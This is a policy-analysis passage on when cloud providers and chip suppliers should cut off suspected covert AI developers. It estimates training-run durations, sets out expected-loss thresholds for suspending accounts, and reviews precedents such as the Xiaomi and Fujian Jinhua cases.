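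## How long to wait: training time, legal time and the value of watching

A cut-off can come too late even when the evidence is good. Moonshot had already unveiled Kimi K3 when the White House accused it, and BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after officials inspected one of its sites. The time available to investigate depends on how soon the training run will finish and how quickly the chosen measure takes effect.

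### How long a training run takes

The length of a run follows from its size and the speed of the chips:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

The last number is the seconds in a day. An H100's top speed is about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, takes:

- on 20,000 chips: 10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400) = 146 days
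- on 100,000 chips: 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400) = 29 days

An investigator can easily get the chip's speed wrong by a factor of two. NVIDIA lists 1,979 × 10^12 operations per second for the H100 on 16-bit numbers, marked with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, the asterisk means "with sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip parameters set to zero, and the speed without it is half as high. An investigator who used the larger figure would expect the 146-day run to finish in 73 days. The run would take 73 days if the developer trained on 8-bit numbers instead, at the same efficiency, because the H100 processes those twice as fast. A provider that doesn't know which format a customer uses should therefore plan for the shorter time.

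Better software also shortens runs. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software tuning made Nvidia's systems 20% to 85% faster, depending on the model and task, in the latest round of an industry test of training speed. A 20% speed gain would cut the 146-day run to 122 days.

Newer chips make a much bigger difference. A B200's TPP of 36,000 implies a speed of 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, more than twice the H100's. Tan reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. The largest cluster that Hardwareluxx mentions is SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300s. The table is based on the assumption that each of these chips is as fast as a B200 and that every cluster achieves 40% of its peak speed, which is optimistic for the largest one.

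| Cluster | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 15 days | 146 days | 2 years |
| 15,000 B200s | 9 days | 86 days | 14 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days | 146 days |
| Colossus 2 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 12 days |

OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month. A run that once gave investigators about three months now takes a day or two on the largest sites. Although nobody can hide a site that big, a tenant could hide a short run among the site's other work.

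Training runs also have a practical maximum length. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months) are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later with better chips and training methods would overtake the slower one. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 8.6 months takes about 11,000 H100s. A developer that can't get newer chips has less to gain by starting later, so it might accept a longer run. Even so, investigators should rarely count on having more than a year, and part of that time has usually passed before they discover the run.

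### How quickly each measure takes effect

A cloud provider can suspend an account within hours, which stops the training run. Other measures take longer, and the table compares their delays with the length of a 10^26 FLOP run.

| Delay | Where it arises | Share of the run done meanwhile, on 20,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Suspending a cloud account | Less than 0.1% | 0.1% |
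| 1 day | Google Cloud's usual notice for a breach of its use policy | 0.7% | 3% |
| 30 days | AWS's notice for ending a contract without a reason | 21% | All of it |
| 90 days | The November 2026 rule's deadline for existing rentals | 62% | Three complete runs |

The 90-day period matters most for a large customer that was already renting when the rule appeared. Tencent's 15,000 B200s, if they were all running in one cluster, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 86 days, just before the deadline. Tan describes such rentals as legal and open, so this would not make Tencent a covert developer. But a covert developer with the same number of chips would have the same 90 days if its host applied the deadline without checking who the customer was.

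A supplier can stop a shipment within a few days, since it only has to keep the goods in its warehouse. The effect on training comes later, because new servers can take weeks or months to install. The supplier can therefore often spend two weeks asking questions before it ships the chips and loses control of them. Under Morrison Foerster's reading of the November rule, the 30-day grace period for shipments already in transit is conditional, so the supplier must check that a shipment qualifies before letting it continue.

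Stopping deliveries of new chips has little effect on a run if the developer already has enough of them, unless it plans to add more during the run. Epoch AI believes adding chips partway through is possible with some engineering effort. Suppose a developer starts a run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s and expects 20,000 more on day 50. With the delivery, the run would finish around day 98. Without it, the run would take the full 146 days. Blocking the delivery would therefore give investigators another 48 days, though it would not stop the run.

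From these delays a supplier can work out the last day on which a measure would still be useful:

last useful day = day the run would finish − days the measure takes to work

It is hard for a provider to predict when a training run will finish, because it can calculate how much computing a customer has used but not how much more the customer intends to use. After 40 days of training on 20,000 H100s, a customer has done about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It has 106 days left if it is aiming for 10^26 FLOP, but only 33 if it is aiming for 5 × 10^25. The end date of the customer's reservation is one clue. Without such a clue, the provider should plan around the earliest plausible finishing date.

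### The probability that justifies a cut-off

A supplier that waits for certainty will usually miss the last useful day, so it has to act on a probability. Let P be the probability that the customer is guilty, L1 the loss from wrongly cutting off an innocent customer, and L2 the loss from wrongly carrying on with a guilty one. The expected loss is (1 − P) × L1 from cutting off and P × L2 from carrying on. Cutting off is better when:

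P × L2 > (1 − P) × L1

which is the same as:

P > L1 ÷ (L1 + L2)

Legal scholars apply the same reasoning to standards of proof. Kaplan's formula, described in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, sets the probability of guilt needed to convict by comparing the harm of acquitting a guilty person with the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful, as in the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, the threshold would be 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

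A closer parallel is the preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court makes before it has decided a case. Posner (1986) set out a version of the formula for these orders in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. In that case, a supplier had cut off a distributor, which sued for breach of contract and obtained an injunction. Posner's version counts only irreparable harms, meaning those that a later judgment can't put right. A cloud customer's loss of a week of computing is mostly reparable, since the provider can refund it and restore the account, but destroying the customer's only copy of a model would be irreparable.

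L1 and L2 therefore depend on the measure. The table uses invented losses for three measures. The rows don't need a common unit because only the ratio of L1 to L2 within each row matters. The table also compares the thresholds with two probabilities from the invented example of 1,000 cloud customers, in which a customer with one flag was 8% likely to be a covert developer and a customer with two independent flags was 62% likely to be one.

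| Measure | L1 | L2 | Act above | At 8% | At 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on new shipments | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Suspended account | 1 | 1 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Permanent termination | 9 | 1 | 90% | No | No |

The threshold for holding a shipment is low because a mistaken hold only delays an honest buyer, while chips shipped by mistake cannot be recovered. Suspending an account needs more evidence because it interrupts work in progress. The high threshold for termination is based on the assumption that the provider has already suspended the account. Suspension stops the run, so the provider loses little by waiting longer to terminate the account, whereas an innocent customer could lose its data and its business if the account were terminated.

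At 62%, for example, suspending has an expected loss of 0.38, lower than the 0.62 for refusing to suspend. Terminating has an expected loss of 9 × 0.38, or 3.42, which is higher than the 0.62 for waiting.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of L2. After one flag, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the customer is innocent. Suspension would be justified even then if continuing to serve a guilty customer were more than 11 times as bad as suspending an innocent one. Someone who believes the model could help kill large numbers of people would judge the harm to be that lopsided, while someone worried only about a missing form would not. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes acknowledge that the formula requires numerical values and comparisons between people. Here an innocent customer bears one loss and the public bears most of the other, so a supplier that counts only its own rent and fines may set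 a very different threshold from a government's.

P also has to be the probability of whatever would cause the loss, such as a hidden violation, not just the probability that the customer is training a model.

### When a cut-off might not stop the run

The simple formula assumes that a cut-off works, but the developer may find another provider or supplier. If a cut-off prevents the harm only with probability s, its benefit shrinks in proportion and the threshold rises to:

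P > L1 ÷ (L1 + s × L2)

If s is 50%, the threshold for suspending an account rises from 50% to 67%, so a customer who is 62% likely to be guilty would keep the account. The threshold for holding a shipment rises from 5% to 9.5%, so one flag at 8% would no longer be enough to hold it.

When a customer is hard to stop, a supplier can often raise s rather than tolerate the customer. It might coordinate with the other firms that serve the customer, or ask BIS to send all of them "is-informed" letters on the same day. A provider can also suspend an account without notice where its contract allows, so that the customer has no time to copy the latest version of the model.

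### When more evidence is worth waiting for

The formula also treats the choice as final, but a supplier can often wait a few days for another test. For the customer at 62%, with L1 and L2 both equal to 1, suspending the account now has an expected loss of 0.38. Suppose instead that the provider first runs a third independent test, which again catches 90% of covert developers and wrongly flags 5% of other customers, and suspends the account only if the result is positive.

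The provider would then have a probability of about 0.02 (0.38 × 0.05) of suspending an innocent customer and about 0.06 (0.62 × 0.1) of letting a guilty one continue. Waiting reduces the expected loss from 0.38 to 0.08, so it is much better, provided that the run can't finish first and the customer doesn't find out.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as a guilty customer becomes more likely to finish or move the run before the test result arrives. In this example, it disappears once that probability exceeds about 54%. If the test takes three days, a provider should wait when the run has 100 days left, but not when it has two.

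More evidence has no value if it can't change the decision. If continuing to serve a guilty customer were 10 times as bad as suspending an innocent one, the provider should suspend the account when the probability of guilt is above 9%. A negative result on the third test would lower that probability from 62% to about 15%, which is still above the threshold. The provider would suspend the account whatever the result, so it should do so immediately and run the test afterwards.

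The harm from waiting also doesn't build up evenly. Most of it comes from the finished model, so waiting three days in the middle of a training run may do almost no harm, while the same delay at the end could let the developer finish the model. Waiting mid-run can do more harm if the partly trained model is already useful.

### What a provider gains by watching

A provider can watch a suspect's usage for as long as the suspect remains a customer. Heim and Egan thought the United States could therefore let Chinese companies keep renting cloud computing and restrict access quickly if a serious danger appeared. They also thought that cutting everyone off prematurely would push customers to countries with less regulation and give China more reason to develop its own chips. Heim and colleagues raise the same concern about overseeing cloud providers in general, and argue that many countries would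 have to adopt oversight together to stop developers from moving.

The National Law Review describes the growth of Southeast Asian data centers after the chip controls, and this growth is some evidence that demand moves in this way. An individual suspect can move faster than an industry. Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first newspaper article about it.

Intelligence agencies have their own reasons to wait. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that rents from them may reveal how advanced its work is. Tan leaves open how valuable this would be. It might be worth little, because Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States, knowing that the US government can collect intelligence more easily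 at home. Developers with a lot to hide are especially unlikely to rent where agencies can watch them.

Tan also reports an argument that the United States can use a general cloud cut-off only once and should save it for when Chinese AI becomes more threatening. This argument supports caution about cutting off a whole country, but it applies much less to closing one suspicious account, because the government can still close others later.

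Watching an open account means checking its usage records often enough to act on them. Heim and Egan suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing power each region rents. These figures could reveal a trend, such as a country's developers splitting their work into smaller jobs, but six months is longer than either of the H100 runs calculated above. They also proposed private set intersection, which is more useful for watching individual customers. This cryptographic method lets providers discover that they share a customer without showing each other their full customer lists. Two providers that each see half of a run could then recognise it as a single run, with less risk of breaking competition law.

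Their advice also rested on a judgment, made in December 2023, that existing models had not yet shown national security risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions. That judgment is now out of date. By June 2026 the US government was restricting two American models over what foreign military intelligence might do with them. Watching still has the advantages they described, but a mistake about when to stop watching now does more harm.

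### Finished models and stockpiles

If a provider watches for too long, the developer may move the model elsewhere. The parameters of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. The developer could copy them to another country in 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A copy from which training can resume is several times larger, because it includes other numbers needed for training, but sending it would take only an hour or two. Google Cloud's 24 hours' notice would give the developer more than enough time to send either copy.

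Once a copy of the model has left the cloud provider's servers, officials can no longer control the model by closing the developer's account. They can seize servers and fine the company, but they have no way to know how many copies exist. This is the strongest reason to act before a training run finishes, even on incomplete evidence.

Delay also gives a developer time to stock up if it knows a cutoff is coming. Huawei is the best-documented example. The US government put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, but for another year the listing did not stop TSMC from making most of Huawei's chips in Taiwan. Huawei used the time to stockpile, and its inventories grew by 73% in 2019, to about 167 billion yuan ($24 billion), while its revenue grew by 19%. In May 2020 the government extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using US technology. It allowed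 another 120 days for deliveries of chips already in production, and TSMC's shipments ended in mid-September, 16 months after the listing.

The stockpile did not save Huawei's phone business in the long run, because the company could not replace the chips as they ran out. A developer that needs chips for only one training run is in a better position. With 20,000 H100s in its own building, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in five months without receiving another chip.

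Rented computing power is harder to stockpile because customers can't save unused hours. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to Tan, but a reservation won't help if the operator has to stop serving them. With a warning, however, a customer can work faster. A developer that needs 146 days on 20,000 H100s could meet a 90-day deadline by renting about 32,500. An announced deadline may therefore increase the amount of training in the months before it.

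Watching works best for a cloud account that the provider can close within the hour, because the provider loses little by waiting. It works badly for chip shipments, which the supplier can't see or stop after delivery, and for any measure that requires long public notice. A supplier should be quick to hold chips but can be slower to close an account, as long as somebody competent is watching it and knows the last day on which closing it would still help.

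### Temporary steps

A supplier can act early without permanently harming an innocent customer if it starts with reversible measures and gives each one an expiry date. The periods below are illustrative, and a provider would have to shorten them for a fast cluster.

| Step | Evidence needed | Expires after | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the records and question the customer | Any unexplained flag | 3 days | A partial answer that the supplier can check |
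| Hold new chips and refuse extra capacity | 5% | 14 days | Unresolved red flags or new evidence |
| Suspend the account and preserve its data | 50% | 7 days | An order from officials |
| Continue the suspension under that order | 50%, with facts that officials can defend | 30 days | A new decision, after hearing the customer |

Termination comes after these steps and requires a probability above 90%. Because it is hard to undo, the provider should keep the customer's data until any appeal is over.

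With an expiry date, somebody has to review the evidence again. Without one, an unsure official can leave a temporary measure in place indefinitely, as can happen on the Entity List. An expiry date also reduces the loss from a mistaken suspension. If a time limit halves L1 for a suspension and leaves L2 unchanged, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%, so the provider can act sooner.

If a hold on a shipment lapses because officials were slow, a guilty customer could get its chips. When the hold expires, the supplier should therefore have to make a decision, and the goods should not be released automatically. A supplier with unresolved red flags can't lawfully ignore them on day 15 just because its own deadline has passed, so it would have to refuse the order or send the file to BIS. A suspended account, by contrast, should be restored if officials have not produced an order within seven days,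 and the provider should keep monitoring it.

Suppose a customer opens an account for inference with 20,000 H100s, and on day 40 the provider notices that the customer is using it for training. The provider saves the records, asks for an explanation by day 43, and refuses to add chips. The customer's answer is vague. On day 47 a second, independent check also points to a covert developer, and the provider suspends the account without notice. If the customer was aiming for 10^26 FLOP, it has completed 32% of the run. Officials have until day 54 to issue an order, and an innocent customer would lose a week.

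The same schedule is too slow for 100,000 H100s. If the first flag comes on day 20, the suspension takes effect on day 27, when the run is 92% complete. A developer that had saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere could finish the run in about 11 days on 20,000 H100s. For a cluster of that size, the provider would need to hear from the customer and complete its second check within a day or two of the first flag.

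## The costs of cutting off before a violation is proven

Hypothetical losses can illustrate how much evidence a cut-off needs, but four older cases show the harm that acting on suspicion has caused. In each case, the US government acted first, and a court or a search later tested the suspicion or the decision. None involved AI training, and the measure against Xiaomi restricted investors rather than suppliers.

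| Case | What the US government did | What happened later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Yinhe, 1993 | Tracked a Chinese ship and pressed for a search | The search found none of the suspected chemicals | About a month |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Put a memory-chip maker on the Entity List | A judge acquitted it of economic espionage | 64 months |
| Changji Esquel, 2020 | Put a textile company on the Entity List | An appeals court declined to examine the evidence | 24 months |
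| Xiaomi, 2021 | Labelled a phone maker a military company | A judge blocked the designation | 57 days |

### Fujian Jinhua

In October 2018 the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua was close to starting production of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Its plant cost $6 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. BIS put the company on the Entity List on October 30. Suppliers then needed a license to send it anything covered by the EAR, and BIS's policy was to refuse applications by default.

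The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018), gave little explanation, stating that Jinhua posed "a significant risk of becoming involved" in activities that could harm national security. A press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018), was more specific. The department thought the plant's output would probably depend on American technology, and expected that output to threaten the long-term survival of US companies that make memory chips for military systems.

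Jinhua could not easily replace the American equipment and engineers it relied on. Its suppliers left and production stalled.

Within days of the listing, the Justice Department announced criminal charges accusing Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. Neither the notice nor the press release mentioned these charges. According to the South China Morning Post, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty in February 2024, after a non-jury trial, because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data. Micron had already settled its own dispute with Jinhua, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*.

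The acquittal is weaker evidence against the listing than it may seem, because prosecutors had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, while BIS needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a significant risk. BIS described a risk that a new plant would drive American suppliers out of business, which could exist even if Jinhua had stolen nothing. The suspicion of theft also had some basis, since Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020.

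But the press release referred to "likely U.S.-origin technology", so the suspected theft probably influenced the decision. An acquittal on that point was a good reason to review the listing, but the procedure didn't require it. Even after a review, removing Jinhua from the list would have taken a unanimous committee vote.

### Xiaomi

On January 14, 2021, the Defense Department designated Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company". The designation would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares and made existing shareholders sell within a year. The department gave its reasons, in a two-page memo, only after Xiaomi sued.

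The memo relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. The company was investing heavily in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and a Chinese ministry had named its chief executive an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), found this evidence unconvincing. Every competitive phone maker was investing in 5G and AI. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the heads of companies that make infant formula and chili sauce.

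The memo also misquoted the law it was applying. That law covers companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry, and the government's lawyers argued that sharing a common purpose could be enough. Judge Rudolph Contreras held that the phrase meant effective control or common ownership. The government said it did not plan to rely on any further evidence.

By mid-February, Xiaomi's share price had fallen 9.5%, cutting its market value by about $10 billion, while its competitors' shares rose. A major European customer withdrew from a planned partnership, and two other large customers said they would have to focus on other brands. The US government's designation did not forbid any of them to buy Xiaomi's phones, but the accusation was enough to make them leave. A company publicly named as a suspected covert developer could expect similar treatment from banks and landlords.

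Contreras blocked the designation on March 12, three days before the investment ban was due to begin. He gave the government extra deference because the case concerned national security, but still found that it had acted on "paltry evidence". In May the government and Xiaomi agreed on a proposed final order in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), and the court vacated the designation. Xiaomi could not recover its losses from the government, which has sovereign immunity against such claims.

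The same judge blocked a second designation that month, in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (Contreras, 2021). The Pentagon has since faced other lawsuits over how it names military companies. It briefly removed Hesai, which makes sensors for self-driving cars, from its list after the company sued, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military*.

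### Changji Esquel and the limits of judicial review

A company on the Entity List has much less chance of winning in court than Xiaomi had. Changji Esquel runs a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang, a region where the US government has found that China abuses the human rights of Uyghurs. In July 2020 the Commerce Department added Changji and ten other companies to the list. It stated that Changji used forced labour but didn't publish the facts behind that conclusion. Changji denied the allegation and asked the department to take it off the list, then sued in 2021.

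The appeals court did not decide who was right about the labour. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that Xiaomi used to make the government defend its evidence. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, explained that Changji could therefore argue only that the department had acted "ultra vires", or outside its legal powers. To win, a company has to show that:

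- Congress ruled out ordinary review only by implication, not expressly
- the company has no other procedure for bringing its claim
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

The court has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. Changji argued that the department could list companies only over matters like weapons and terrorism. The court rejected this because another part of the act lets the department take any other action needed to carry out the act's purposes, which include protecting human rights.

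Changji also argued that the department had not shown the "specific and articulable facts" that the Entity List standard requires. Katsas replied that this kind of review gave the court "no occasion to flyspeck an order's factual findings or explanation". He also doubted that a company could use such review to enforce the standard at all, because the standard comes from BIS's regulations, not the act.

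This greatly weakens the Entity List's main protection for an innocent company. BIS must have specific facts to list a company, but a judge will not normally check whether it has them. If the Defense Department's two-page memo had supported an Entity List entry instead, Xiaomi would probably have lost. The appeal did not settle Changji's separate claim that the listing violated its constitutional right to due process, so a listed company may still be able to make that argument.

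Changji got no remedy. Its parent group, Esquel, could not agree on a resolution with the Commerce Department, according to Just Style's *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement action*. Human rights groups welcomed the ruling. A lawyer for one of them, quoted in UHRP's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker*, called it a warning that companies profiting from forced labour could lose access to American goods. If Changji did use forced labour, the listing was justified and the court's restraint harmed no innocent party, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did because nobody tested the evidence in public.

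### The Yinhe

The Chinese container ship Yinhe left China in July 1993. US intelligence agencies believed it was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, two ingredients of poison gas, to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) that he and his colleagues considered this "solid gold". The intelligence went to the White House in the President's daily briefing.

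The US first tried to check the cargo quietly. In Singapore, customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's manifest but couldn't open it because the other containers left no room for its doors. The manifest confirmed that the container was going to Iran, but not what was in it.

When China denied the accusation, American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, and US diplomats pressed Gulf states to let it dock for inspection. The standoff lasted 24 days, according to the Clinton Presidential Library's *Yin He Incident*. Saudi officials then led a search of the ship's 600 containers in the port of Dammam, with American experts watching. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and the searchers found neither chemical anywhere on board.

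The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. It also used the mistake to cast doubt on an unrelated American accusation that it had sold missile parts to Pakistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Tkacik said that Chinese officials cited the Yinhe for years afterwards as a reason to ignore American intelligence.

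Nobody has publicly established what went wrong. Some US officials thought the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way. Tkacik could not rule out a deliberate Chinese trap or a container that missed the ship. According to the Stanford University News Service, Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, said his sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but Chinese customs stopped them. If so, the intelligence was accurate when the agencies collected it but had gone out of date by the time the government acted on it.

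Former CIA director Robert Gates defended the decision, arguing that a government trying to stop the spread of weapons has to act on credible information and will sometimes be wrong. A few months later, a search of another ship with cargo from China found banned chemicals, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*. One empty search was therefore not a good reason to stop searching. Unlike Jinhua and Changji, the Yinhe also had an inspection that could settle the question and clear the suspect.

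### Costs to everyone else

A cut-off can hurt people who aren't suspected of anything. Suppose a covert developer rents 1,000 of the 5,000 H100s in a data center. If the operator closes its account, the other customers are unaffected. If officials persuade the operator to shut down the building, customers using the other 4,000 chips lose computing time worth $192,000 a day, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Putting the operator on the Entity List is slower but also affects every customer, because it can cut off spare parts and software updates, as Outlook India points out.

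These losses occur whether or not the suspect is guilty, so the decision rule has to include them separately. If C is the loss to other people, a cut-off is better when:

P > (L1 + C) ÷ (L1 + L2)

If L1 (the loss from a mistaken cut-off) and L2 (the loss from mistakenly carrying on) are both 1, the threshold for cutting off is 50% when C (the harm to others) is 0 and 70% when C is 0.4. If C is as large as L2, no amount of proof justifies the cut-off, and officials need to find a narrower measure. Closing a single account is usually narrower, provided the operator can identify the account.

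American cloud companies may also lose customers they had no reason to suspect. A foreign bank choosing a provider has to consider whether the US government could interrupt its service because of someone else's conduct. The June 2026 directive, for example, led Anthropic to disable two models for all users. This loss is hard to measure because customers choose providers for many reasons. It is probably smaller when a provider closes one account for a stated reason than when it shuts down a whole service without explanation.

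### The affiliates rule and China's rare earths

A foreign government can retaliate against industries unconnected to the suspect. The clearest recent example followed the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on September 29, 2025, to stop listed companies from buying through their subsidiaries. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Previously, BIS did not apply a company's Entity List entry to a legally separate subsidiary unless the subsidiary was acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell" for its parent, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025).

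The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds together listed companies' stakes in a subsidiary, so two listed companies with 30% and 20% are enough to trigger the rule. The rule let investigators check ownership records instead of having to establish the subsidiary's purpose.

In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, metals that carmakers, defence companies and chipmakers need and whose supply China dominates. The Affiliates Rule was not China's only grievance, since it had already restricted some rare earths in April during a dispute over tariffs. At a summit in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, the US agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule's suspension began on November 10, 2025, six weeks after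 the rule took effect, and was due to last a year (Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*, 2025).

The rule did not return when the year ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September 2026 that the two countries would extend their truce to January 10, 2027, and on November 9 BIS extended the suspension to the same date. BIS did not change the rule or consider the public comments on it, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions will return when the suspension expires.

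Until then, a listed company can create a subsidiary that is not on the list. If the parent is Chinese, this matters less for advanced chips than for other goods, because a separate rule already requires a license based on where the parent is headquartered. It matters more for a Singapore-based company like Megaspeed. If Megaspeed set up a wholly owned company in Japan, BIS would have to name that company or show that it was a front.

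Law firms differ on a supplier's duties while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Lowenstein Sandler says that BIS suspended all the changes the rule made. One of those changes was a new red flag requiring suppliers that know of a listed part-owner to find out how much it owns. Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), say that this duty still applies. A supplier would be wise to ask about the stake either way, since a listed owner raises the question of who will use the chips.

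### The listings that Commerce held back

Fear of retaliation can also delay action against companies already approved for listing. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the US had held off adding DeepSeek, memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, CXMT and others in 2025, but Commerce had not published the entries, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). People familiar with the matter said that Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

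A US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced chips. The report also described dozens of companies that officials identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and others due to be listed because they supplied Russian drones. More evidence would not have ended the delay for the companies the committee had approved, because Commerce was worried about Beijing's reaction, not the strength of the case.

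China's foreign ministry urged the US to stop "weaponizing" trade and technology issues. Experts quoted in the Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the reported delay a positive signal for relations. Because the US needs rare earths, keeping the truce may matter more to its government than blacklisting another chip reseller. But the delay can also harm suppliers. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that a blacklist entry is most useful for obscure companies, whose business American suppliers may know nothing about. A supplier that finds no entry for a customer can't assume that officials consider that customer safe.

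It is also hard to predict when China will retaliate. The Pentagon published a new list of Chinese military companies in February 2026 and withdrew it at once, before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It issued a similar list on June 8, after the summit, naming Alibaba and Baidu. China protested but had taken no specific countermeasure when Mondaq published *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List* (2026), though it had retaliated a month earlier against US sanctions on Chinese oil refineries.

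Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it in November were all outside China, although one is a subsidiary of Alibaba. If officials act mainly where retaliation is unlikely, whether a suspect is cut off will depend more on its government's ability to retaliate than on its own conduct. BIS could reduce this problem by sending confidential is-informed letters to a suspect's main suppliers while a public listing is on hold.

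### Whether officials should wait for proof

Critics object that a cut-off before trial punishes a company that may have done nothing wrong. The government replies that export controls exist to prevent harm. BIS's notice about Jinhua justified the listing by its ability to "prevent activities contrary to the national security interests", and an agency cannot prevent activities if it has to wait for them to happen. This is a good reason to act on a probability, but a poor reason to keep a restriction for years without checking whether the danger still exists, because an outdated precaution harms the company as much as a penalty does.

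Someone outside the investigation needs to review secret evidence, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether it is strong or weak. Officials can have good reason to keep evidence secret. An intercepted message may be the only proof of who controls a front company, and publishing it could expose the source. Such evidence can be sound even if officials can't show it to the suspect, but it can also be wrong. The State Department said the Yinhe intelligence came from "a number of credible sources", yet searchers who acted on it found a container of toys. In the Xiaomi case, outsiders learned how weak the evidence was only because a lawsuit forced the government to produce it.

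Waiting for a conviction would make most cut-offs useless. The Jinhua verdict came 1,946 days after the listing, long enough for 13 successive training runs of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s. A trial may also end without a verdict. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Pangang companies a week after the trial began, without explaining why, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). Courts can decide narrower questions faster. Xiaomi obtained its injunction 42 days after suing because the judge only had to decide whether the government's file supported its decision.

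Officials who suspect a covert developer should therefore be free to act early, but they still need solid evidence for their decision. Neither Xiaomi's award nor its 5G plans required a decision that week, and officials could have made a few phone calls to find out who else had received the award.

### Safeguards

Officials should give the suspect a reason specific enough to answer. An honest company cannot disprove "a significant risk of diversion," but it would know which records to produce if told "We cannot account for 3,000 chips delivered to this address in March." If some of the evidence is secret, officials could give the company an unclassified summary and give the full file to an independent reviewer with a security clearance. They can provide the reason a few days after the cutoff takes effect, so that a guilty developer gets no warning.

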